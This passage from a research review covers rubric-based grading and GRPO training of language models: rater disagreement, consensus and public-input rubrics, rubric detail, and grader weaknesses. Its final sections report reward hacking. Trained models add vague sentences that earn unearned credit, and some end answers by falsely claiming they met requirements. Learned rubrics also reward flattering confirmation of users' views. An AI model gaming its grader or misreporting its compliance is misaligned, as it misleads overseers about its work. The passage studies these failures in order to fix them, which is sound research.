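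The two papers differ more over what disagreement means. In prescriptive annotation, it is a sign that raters made mistakes or the guidelines need work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as possible evidence that reasonable people hold different positions. They cite a study in which model graders disagreed in 85% of scenarios about a rule on benefiting humanity, and they argue that full agreement might have been even more troubling because it would have hidden the choice. Their theory is hard to test with model graders alone, since both agreement and disagreement fit it. Researchers would also need to measure how people read the rule, which this conceptual paper doesn't do.

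One practical check comes from the content-policy specialist Dave Willner. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the policy's writers, who decide what the text should mean. This would catch wording that the model interprets inconsistently, but not a contested term that it interprets the same way every time.

### Does a model spread an author's quirk further than people do?

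Suppose the person who wrote the shop's rubric believes that a courteous reply must include an apology, and few other people agree. If 12 of 20 human raters apply the rule and eight ignore it, replies without an apology lose, on average, 60% of the points the rule is meant to deduct. The split also lowers the measured agreement between raters, which may lead someone to look at the rule. A model grader that follows the rule would make the full deduction every time, with no disagreement to draw attention to the rule.

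On this reasoning, a model should apply an author's quirk more uniformly than a varied group of people would. None of the studies described so far tests this inference directly, but some of the earlier evidence fits it. Kohli's models often made the same errors, and Lin's graders gave nearly the same scores when they shared a rubric. Adding models might therefore dilute a quirk less than adding people would.

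However, detailed guidelines also made Röttger and colleagues' 20 annotators nearly uniform, so uniformity comes partly from the guidelines and not only from the grader. Models also don't always do what a rubric's author asks. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criteria, a small grader kept most of its verdicts, although some of those may have been correct. In the experiments that reassigned the definitions of labels, models often kept the familiar meanings. Such a grader would apply its own reading of "courteous" throughout, instead of the author's.

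How far a rubric author's quirk spreads probably depends on the kind of quirk. A model can easily check for an apology, so it would apply a rule about apologies almost everywhere. If the author uses "courteous" in an unusual sense without explaining it, the model will probably apply its usual sense of the word instead. Researchers could test this by giving a group of people and several models the same rubric with and without an odd requirement. The share of verdicts that changed, and how much that share varied between graders, would show whether people or models spread the quirk further.

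### More authors and consensus criteria

The simplest remedy is to have more than one person write or review the rubric. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts wrote criteria for each question and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Experts agreed 93.9% of the time on whether the rubrics were valid. This is good evidence that the rubrics contain few plain errors, but an expert who accepts a colleague's criteria might have chosen different ones or weighted them differently. People in one profession may also share habits that outsiders would question.

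*PRBench* also required criteria to be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets them. Such a rule would exclude a criterion like "natural Korean phrasing". It keeps one reader's taste out of the score, but it can also exclude a quality that matters to every reader.

A panel can also vote on which criteria are essential. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses an old measure from test design, the content validity ratio:

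CVR = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of panel members. If four out of five members call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. With three votes it is 0.2, and with two it is −0.2. The measure makes a lone author's favourite criterion easy to spot. But the paper's panel consists of five personas that GPT-5.5 generates from the task's instructions. Five personas from one model may well share its assumptions, so their votes are much weaker evidence of consensus than votes from five people would be.

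Very few of HealthBench's physician-written criteria are consensus criteria, so a rubric author who kept only what everyone agreed on would lose most of the detail that makes prompt-specific rubrics useful.

*Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) took the opposite approach with a group of teachers evaluating AI tools. It told each teacher to build a personal rubric and not to avoid personal values. The teachers then questioned one another's drafts in pairs, revised them and shared them in small groups. Writing the drafts separately preserves differences that a single joint draft might hide, but someone still has to decide what to do when the rubrics conflict.

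### Public input

OpenAI tried this on a larger scale. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked over 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It reports that they largely agreed with the Model Spec and that it made some changes where they disagreed.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned input from about 1,000 people in 19 countries into rubrics. Participants ranked four replies to a question on a sensitive topic, then rated six suggested criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions remained.

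The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it under one criterion, and should include relevant Islamic context under another. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are supposed to be compatible, and it leaves out both of these. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

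One of their examples shows how strong those perspectives can be. A parent asks for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric requires the response to keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, and also to state that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some parents would see that statement as the kind of opinion the rubric rules out.

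The scoring formula for the full version also affects whose opinion counts. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added, so each of those has only one rating. If the participant rated it at 10, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10 points. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average also contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. One person's strong preference can therefore count as much as a moderate preference shared by 16 people.

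The rubrics predict preferences to some extent. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the questions, participants preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about three quarters of pairs, but an average ranking is easier to match than an individual's. One of the three replies to each question had been rewritten to meet some of the criteria, so the result is better evidence that people like replies that follow the rubric than that the rubric can rank ordinary replies.

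OpenAI still had a large influence on the result. It based the synthetic questions on principles from its own Model Spec, supplied the suggested criteria, and used language models to remove criteria that were unclear or too subjective. But Hitzig and colleagues published the full set, so someone who objects to a criterion can remove it and check whether the ranking of models changes.

### Criteria from preference data

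Researchers can also infer criteria from what people choose or write instead of asking for them directly. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' inline comments. Its rubric for reviewing research proposals grew from five criteria to nine and came to include whether a method was feasible. This approach can recover standards that experts apply without thinking to write them down, but the result still depends on whose comments the system learns from.

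Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, deliberately base rubrics on one user's preferences. Their system reads the user's past writing, proposes criteria and keeps those that the user's own texts consistently meet. Training then favours criteria that separate the user's real writing from good imitations. If a user always writes in short paragraphs, a rubric for that user's writing assistant should reward them, but the same criterion would bias a benchmark that compares models for everyone.

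Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, inferred rubrics for two groups of people. They started with two reward models, which learn from many human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. One was trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The researchers then trained another model to write rubrics that would lead a model grader to the same preferences as the reward models.

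The rubric for ordinary users gives the most weight to relevant, usable content, "even if minor inaccuracies" remain. It also favours a confident tone that confirms the user's view. The experts' rubric gives more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly, and penalizes invented details. The two groups saw different questions and answers, so some of the contrast may come from the material rather than their preferences.

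Criteria from preference data can therefore carry a bias towards flattery that few people would knowingly write into a rubric. Because the bias is written in plain words, people can find it and object to it. But the rubrics only partly account for preferences. For the ordinary users, they predicted about 76% of preferences when learned from the reward model's labels and about 64% when learned from people's raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from such a rubric would remove the preference from a model trained on its scores.

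## Do more detailed rubrics train better models?

Developers can use rubric scores to train a model as well as test it. The model being trained, called the *policy model*, answers many prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If detail improves the scores, it might also improve the policy model. Only a handful of published experiments change just the rubric's detail and keep the prompts, policy model and grader fixed. All of them used model graders or answer keys to judge the result. Most other studies vary who or what wrote the rubric.

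### From rubric scores to training

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, as in Gunjal and colleagues' formula. Suppose the electronics shop's rubric has three yes/no criteria: the reply states the return limit correctly (weight 5), names a next step (3) and is courteous (1). A courteous reply with the right limit but no next step scores (5 + 1)/9. A courteous reply with a next step but the wrong limit scores (3 + 1)/9, so training favours the first reply. With equal weights, both would score 2/3 and training would not favour either.

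Most of these studies train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which works like grading on a curve. The policy model writes several answers to one prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average for that group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the shop's model also writes a reply that meets all three criteria (9/9) and one that is merely courteous (1/9), the four rewards average 5/9, with a standard deviation of about 2.9/9. The advantages are +1.37 for the perfect reply, +0.34 for the 6/9 reply, −0.34 for the 4/9 reply and −1.37 for the merely courteous one. Training makes text like the replies with positive advantages a little more likely and text like the others a little less likely.

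GRPO compares answers only within a group, so a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 80% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy model, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. With the usual reward, grading these criteria takes time but doesn't affect what the model learns at that step.

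A rubric can also be too coarse for the policy model to learn from. If a vague rubric gives all four replies full marks, every advantage is zero. In an experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a grader gave one pass-or-fail verdict on all the medical criteria together, and in about two thirds of the groups every reply got the same reward. This is a reason to expect detail to help, provided it separates the answers the policy model actually writes.

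### An earlier test with written principles

Researchers asked a similar question about Constitutional AI before rubric rewards became common. In this method from Anthropic, a model follows written principles to give the feedback that trains another model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared principles about particular traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

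The largest models generalized well from the single principle, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power even though the principle didn't mention it. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and Kundu and colleagues concluded that both general and detailed principles are useful.

Later work mostly moved towards more detail. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI split a safety policy into short yes/no statements, and Gunjal and colleagues had models write separate criteria for every prompt. The success of one broad principle may not carry over to training with detailed criteria like these, because a large model has probably already learned that seeking power is bad but may not have learned which facts an answer about a particular patient needs.

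### General or prompt-specific criteria

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *APTER*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and medical questions. One version of the reward used five equally weighted general criteria, such as logical coherence and computational accuracy. Another used criteria that models wrote for each prompt by choosing relevant items from a framework, adapting them to the question and revising the drafts. Doctoral students built the mathematics framework, and physicians built the medical one.

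The same paper also makes two other comparisons, one with the unrevised drafts and one with prompt-specific rubrics from existing datasets, written without a shared framework. The table shows all the comparisons, with scores as percentages.

| Rubric used in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench (500 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.3 | 23.3 | 55.9 | 45.4 |
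| Five general criteria | 87.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 47.8 |
| Prompt-specific, from existing datasets | 89.7 | 33.0 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Prompt-specific, first drafts | 86.9 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 48.2 |
| Prompt-specific, revised | 90.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 50.5 |

The revised prompt-specific criteria beat the general ones on all four benchmarks. The revised set had about four per question, slightly fewer than the general rubric, so the gain didn't come from having more criteria.

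But Wang and colleagues compare each alternative only with the revised rubric, and comparing the alternatives with each other makes the case for prompt-specific criteria look weaker. The first drafts did worse than the five general criteria on all three mathematics benchmarks, and the rubrics from existing datasets did worse than them on three of the four benchmarks. Writing criteria for each prompt seems to help only if the criteria are good.

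The mathematics results are fairly trustworthy because they come from checking answers. Qwen3-Max, a different model from the training grader but from the same family, judged the HealthBench responses. All five general criteria the paper lists are mathematical, including one about dividing a problem into cases. If the medical runs used them too, the HealthBench comparison was unfair to general rubrics.

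The differences are also small compared with the likely variation between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its main medical experiments three times, and HealthBench scores typically varied by about one point between otherwise identical runs. A 2.7-point gain from one pair of runs is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than training it with prompt-specific criteria. The models that wrote the prompt-specific criteria could also see a reference answer, which gave those criteria a further advantage. Another of their experiments, which used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the reference answer from the effect of tailoring criteria to each prompt.

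| What the training grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No guidance, only a scale from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Prompt-specific criteria, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Prompt-specific criteria, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' own criteria | 34.8% |

Criteria written without a reference answer provided about two thirds of the benefit of criteria based on one, and so did a reference answer alone. Similarly, on BIGGEN-Bench, criteria and a reference answer each gave model graders much of the same help. A rubric's detail may help in training as it does in grading, by giving the grader facts it lacks.

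Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer, but a lead of 0.3 points doesn't support that. The test used physicians' criteria, but GPT-4o-mini was both the training grader and the final judge, so a policy model could have scored well by learning what that grader rewards rather than by giving better answers.

Explicit criteria may matter most when the training grader is weak. Depending on the grader, the policy models of Gunjal and colleagues scored between 0.220 and 0.254 without a rubric and between 0.250 and 0.279 with one. The largest gain, 0.047, came with the small grader Qwen-7B. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also suggests that small graders may need more precise rubrics. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a model trained on separate criteria did better on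 the question set MMLU-Pro than one trained on a reward that relied on the grader's overall preference. These results favour having a rubric, but they don't show how detailed it should be.

General and specific criteria can work better together than either does alone. Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write research plans using seven general guidelines, criteria specific to each research goal, or both. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not the training grader, judged the plans. The model met 12.0% of the criteria before training, 20.9% after training with only the general guidelines, 19.8% with only the specific criteria, and 29.7% with both. However, the test required plans to satisfy both kinds, so training with only one left out part of what the test measured.

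### Few criteria or many

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on only the criteria labelled "essential", and it scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on the full rubrics. About 31% of the criteria in their larger medical dataset were essential. If the share was similar here, removing about two thirds of the criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points. Removing the labels that showed the grader each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%. Neither difference is reliable, because GPT-4o-mini was again both grader and judge, and what looks like nearly the same full-rubric training scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper.

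Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the widest range of rubric sizes. They trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the number of criteria in the rubrics. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks of research with search tools and three sets of exam-style questions. The first row gives the average of the starting model's published scores.

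| Criteria per rubric | Research tasks | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that performance on research tasks improves steadily as rubrics get longer, while short rubrics work better for exam questions. The first conclusion doesn't match their figures, since training with rubrics of 15 to 25 criteria made the model worse at research than it was before. The second has more support, because the shortest rubrics raised exam scores by four points and the longer ones barely changed them. The exam questions have answer keys, so this result doesn't depend on a model's opinion, unlike results on benchmarks for research reports, which normally do.

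The length of these rubrics is hard to separate from their quality. The starting model wrote its own criteria after searching for evidence, and a small model asked for 50 may well add filler. The experiment is better evidence against asking a small model for a long rubric than against long rubrics written by experts.

Yazdani and colleagues had their grader check only a randomly chosen half of each rubric's criteria during training. The policy model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 70.0% of the available points across four datasets before training, 71.4% after training with half the criteria, and 73.8% after training with all of them. Dropping half the criteria therefore removed more than half of the gain. Deliberately writing a shorter rubric would probably do less damage, because the author could keep the most important criteria.

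A detailed rubric doesn't need a separate score for every item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the medical criteria fixed and varied how the training grader scored them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not the training grader, scored the resulting models against the physicians' criteria for each HealthBench prompt. The untrained model scored 26.6. Training raised this to 32.1 when the training grader scored each criterion separately, 33.8 when it scored them in groups whose criteria had to be met together, and 34.9 when it read the whole list and gave one score. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results with a single rating based on the full list.

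The details apparently help the grader even if it doesn't assign points for each one. But all three trained models did worse than the untrained one on a second set of physician criteria because they had learned to exploit their rubrics.

### Weighting criteria by difficulty

Fixed weights such as 5, 3 and 1 record how important an author thinks each criterion is. They don't record how well a criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Yazdani and colleagues borrowed a method for this from educational testing called *item response theory*. It treats each criterion like an exam question, with a probability of passing of

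P(pass) = Φ(a × (z − b)).

Here z is the quality of the answer, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the pass rate rises with quality. Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. If b is 0 and a is 1, a good answer with z = 1 passes 84% of the time and a poor one with z = −1 passes 16% of the time. If a is 0.2 instead, the rates are 58% and 42%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of quality.

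A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and criterion, and updates its predictions as the policy model changes. The reward is the quality value that best fits the answer's pattern of passes and fails, given a prior assumption about how quality varies. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

Compared with the usual weighted sum, this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points on Qwen3.5-2B. Each figure comes from a single training run, and GPT-5.5, which did the grading during training, seems to have judged the results too. The evidence for reweighting is therefore weak except on Qwen3.5-4B.

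The method may be more useful for deciding which criteria to check. The grader checks one criterion at a time, and the method picks the next one by how much it should reveal about the current answers. When the grader checked half the criteria, chosen this way, the policy model scored 73.9%, about the same as with ordinary training on all of them. With the same kind of reward, the model scored 73.2% when the grader checked a random half and 75.2% when it checked every criterion. Choosing the half carefully therefore recovered only about a third of the score lost by checking a random half instead of every criterion.

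### Changing who or what writes the criteria

Other studies vary how the rubric is written, which also changes its content, wording and sometimes its length. They can show that one rubric trains a better model than another, but not that detail is the reason.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. In their example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, so it passes one that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. A separate model confirms the defect, another revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

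One study used rubrics for 2,000 user queries to train three small models. The revised rubrics gave better results than rubrics generated in four other ways on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. During revision, the average number of criteria on one set of questions rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement probably came from better criteria rather than more of them.

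*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that produces longer rubrics, with criteria weighted 5, 3 or 1. A model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. In the first round, the additions raised the average length from 20.6 criteria to 31.0, and the removals reduced it to 26.7. The correlation between the rubrics' scores and scores from experts' rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.395 after the additions and to 0.408 after the removals.

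Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with these rubrics and once with rubrics from a competing automatic method, keeping everything else the same. On 500 other prompts, the first model scored 0.0315 higher against physicians' criteria, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0207 to 0.0427. The grader used in training also scored this test, but the advantage remained when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers. The interval reflects variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs.

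Rubrics written by experts don't necessarily train better models. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with physicians' criteria scored 34.8% and one trained with model-written criteria scored 35.9%, even though the test used physicians' criteria. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the physicians' rubrics had no visible advantage.

AdvancedIF, a benchmark for following complex instructions, also has criteria from experts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on part of it, 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 yes/no criteria each. On the 81 prompts set aside for validation, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and answers became a third shorter. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, and some about content and facts remained unmet. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the training scores and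 apparently the validation scores. The experiment had no second rubric for comparison, so it shows that a model can learn from expert criteria but not whether their detail mattered.

### Research plans that experts preferred

Goel and colleagues had 25 machine learning experts spend 225 hours comparing plans from the trained model with plans from the same model before training. This model was larger than the one in the test with reduced rubrics. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plans.

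The trained model's plans had become more thorough and more complicated. The experts favoured them in 77.1% of judgements on whether a plan addressed the stated requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but in only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility.

A requirement in a rubric helps only as far as the grader can judge it. The training rubric already included "cost and effort efficient" as one of its seven guidelines. As training went on, the training grader, a frozen copy of the original model, gave the plans higher marks for efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave them lower ones. Adding a criterion for feasibility would therefore not have been a complete solution.

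The trained models also seem to have learned habits that aren't specific to any one rubric. When graded by a panel of three models, a version trained on medical papers improved by 15% relative to the original model on machine learning goals. On goals from recent preprints in other sciences, it did better than a version trained on preprints. Criteria about one medical study can't directly help with a physics plan, so the model must have learned something common to many rubrics, such as checking for alternative explanations. General guidelines alone don't seem to be enough, though, since the small model trained only on them did much worse than the one trained on both kinds of criteria.

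The experts did not see plans from a model trained with a less detailed rubric. Their preference shows that this kind of training can produce plans people like better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rubric's detail.

### Does closer agreement with people predict a better model?

Developers often choose a training rubric by how well its scores match people's judgements. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, reports that generating 20 rubrics per item instead of one raised a grader's agreement with human image preferences from 69.8% to 74.4%. It is plausible that the 20 rubrics would also train a better model, but the comparison measured only agreement.

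Results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough test of the connection. For five ways of generating rubrics, they report how often the rubric gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score, and how well models trained on the rubrics performed. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard adjusted for answer length or style.

| Method | Accuracy on answer pairs | BiGGen-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
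|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 70.1% | 68.8 | 30.2 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 71.0% | 69.2 | 29.2 | 53.2 |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 70.8 | 32.4 | 55.2 |
| ChasingTail | 74.0% | 71.6 | 31.9 | 55.0 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 72.1 | 33.6 | 56.6 |

The most accurate rubrics trained the best model, but small differences in accuracy predicted little. The three policy models and these three measures give nine comparisons between any two methods. RubricArmor was 3.1 points more accurate than ChasingTail and did better in all nine. RocketEval was 2.0 points more accurate than TICK and did better in six. ChasingTail was 1.0 points more accurate than RocketEval, and TICK was 0.9 points more accurate than direct prompting, but each did better in only five, which is about what we would expect by chance.

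This is still limited evidence about people, because many of the answer pairs test whether an answer to a mathematics, coding or knowledge question is right, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained models. The nine comparisons also aren't independent, because several of them share the same rubrics and policy models.

Two other studies found similar results. On HealthBench, scores from Rubricon's rubrics correlated with scores from physicians' rubrics at 0.388, compared with 0.365 for the competing method, and Rubricon trained the better model. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria based on a reference answer were best for identifying preferred answers and trained the best model. Criteria written without a reference answer came second, and grading without a rubric came last. However, their "rejected" answers were deliberately altered versions of approved ones, and a grader might tell such pairs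 apart more easily than two honest attempts.

A grader doesn't seem to need high agreement with experts to help train a better model. When three frontier models graded research plans and took a majority vote, their kappa with the experts' consensus was only 0.297. The training grader was weaker than those models, yet experts preferred the plans it helped produce. Many small errors can partly cancel out over thousands of prompts if they don't consistently favour the wrong answers.

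Kappa also counts some errors that don't affect GRPO. Suppose a strict grader gives each of the shop's four replies 1/9 less than a person would. Their scores never match, but GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the difference and leaves the advantages unchanged. A grader can also match people on 90% of criteria and still train a model badly if its mistakes fall on the few criteria that separate one answer from another. For training, it makes more sense to measure how well the grader ranks several answers to the same prompt, for instance with Kendall's tau.

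To settle the question, researchers would need general and prompt-specific rubrics, both short and long, for the same prompts. The same people would write all of them, so that length and authorship don't change together. Before training, people would rank answers from the policy model, and researchers would measure how well the grader reproduced those rankings with each rubric. They would then train several copies of the model on each rubric and have experts compare the final answers without knowing which rubric had produced them. If the rubrics with the highest agreement consistently produced the models that experts preferred, agreement would be a reasonable way to choose a training rubric. People would also need to rank answers from the trained models, because a grader that agrees with them at the start may not agree once the policy model has learned to produce answers that the grader scores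 highly.

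## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

A policy model learns from the grader's verdicts at every training step, whereas the models that answer a benchmark normally had no chance to learn from them. A grading mistake that hardly affects benchmark results can therefore dominate training.

Suppose the electronics shop's grader wrongly accepts "Our return policy has a time limit" as a statement of the 30-day limit. If 2 in 100 ordinary replies contain such a sentence, the error barely changes a benchmark score. In training, however, each of those replies gets the full 5 points for the limit, and a vague sentence is easier to produce than the right number, so the model learns to write such sentences more often. Eventually most replies may contain one, and the same grader with the same rubric would then score most replies wrongly.

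Researchers call this *reward hacking*. When further training keeps raising the training score while the answers get worse, they call it *overoptimization*.

A model trained to satisfy a rubric can learn habits that a human rater would see through. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts how often models end their answers to an instruction-following test with a summary or self-assessment. Before training, 10 of one model's 541 answers ended this way, and one of those claimed to have met the requirements. After training with one kind of rubric reward, 133 did, and 56 of those claimed compliance. The trained model broke 63% of the rules about capital letters. With two other kinds of rubric reward, only 15 to 23 answers ended this way, so the habit isn't inevitable.

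### Training past the peak

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked overoptimization during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

On the medical questions, the two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A constant leniency in one grader can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The medical decline is modest, and the highest of 30 noisy readings will be a little too high, but neither point accounts for the drop on the science questions.

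As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer raises the reward every time. The table gives Claude's scores in per cent.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
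|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ending the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a better model than 600 steps with dropout, but it's hard to know when to stop because the training grader's score doesn't show when the decline begins. Yazdani and colleagues found that training on a random half of the criteria reduced the gain, but the grader they used in training apparently also judged the results, which would hide this kind of benefit.

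*Autorubric* describes a small training run in which the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Unstable training could have caused the fall, which isn't evidence of overoptimization because in overoptimization the training score keeps rising. The reported improvement on validation prompts, from 0.756 to 0.795, is probably a little too high because the researchers used those same prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

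### Better graders make fewer mistakes of the same kinds

Weak graders cause some of the damage. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular checkpoints, they calculated the share of the grader's newly passed criteria that all three models on a frontier panel rejected.

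With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of the criteria the policy model appeared to have learned to satisfy were not satisfied. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

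Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three groups. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion (36.0%), treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it (34.6%), or accepted a related point in place of the specific one (29.4%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of each type without eliminating any type.

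### Credit for content that isn't there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) study *vacuous credit*, in which the grader gives an answer a high score on a criterion although the required information or action is missing. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

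To test how easily it happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. For the first copy, GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet the criterion but kept the general statements around it. For the second, a control, it removed general statements and kept the required content. A grader that checks for the required content should deny credit to the first copy and still give it to the second.

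| Grader | Kept credit without the required content | Kept credit without general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The newer grader did better, but it still gave credit for absent content more than two thirds of the time. The figures are reliable only if GPT-5.5 removed every trace of the required content. They show how little credit a policy model would lose by leaving that content out. They don't mean that 70% or 80% of all credit in training is unearned, since many of the original answers may have met the criterion.

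Even one such error can distort GRPO training. The shop's four replies from earlier scored 9/9, 6/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Suppose the last, which is merely courteous, adds that "our return policy has a time limit" and wrongly gets the 5 points for stating the limit. It now scores 6/9, the same as the reply that gives the correct 30 days. The group average rises from 5/9 to 6.25/9, and the advantage of the correct reply drops from +0.34 to −0.14. Training now makes text like the correct reply slightly less likely, even though that reply's score hasn't changed.

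In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader scores each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with 0.9 for satisfaction and 0 for content gets 0 on that criterion. The method also limits the reward for answers with unsupported claims elsewhere, and has a small separate model try to answer factual questions using only the policy model's text. Between stages of training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy model keeps failing and rewrites ambiguous ones. It keeps a rewrite only if the new wording improves agreement with reference judgements by models and a further check shows that the requirement is unchanged.

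PubMedQA is the clearest test because its 500 biomedical questions have an answer key, so no grader's opinion affects the score. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 72.4 | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Best of three other training algorithms | 76.6 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 72.0 |

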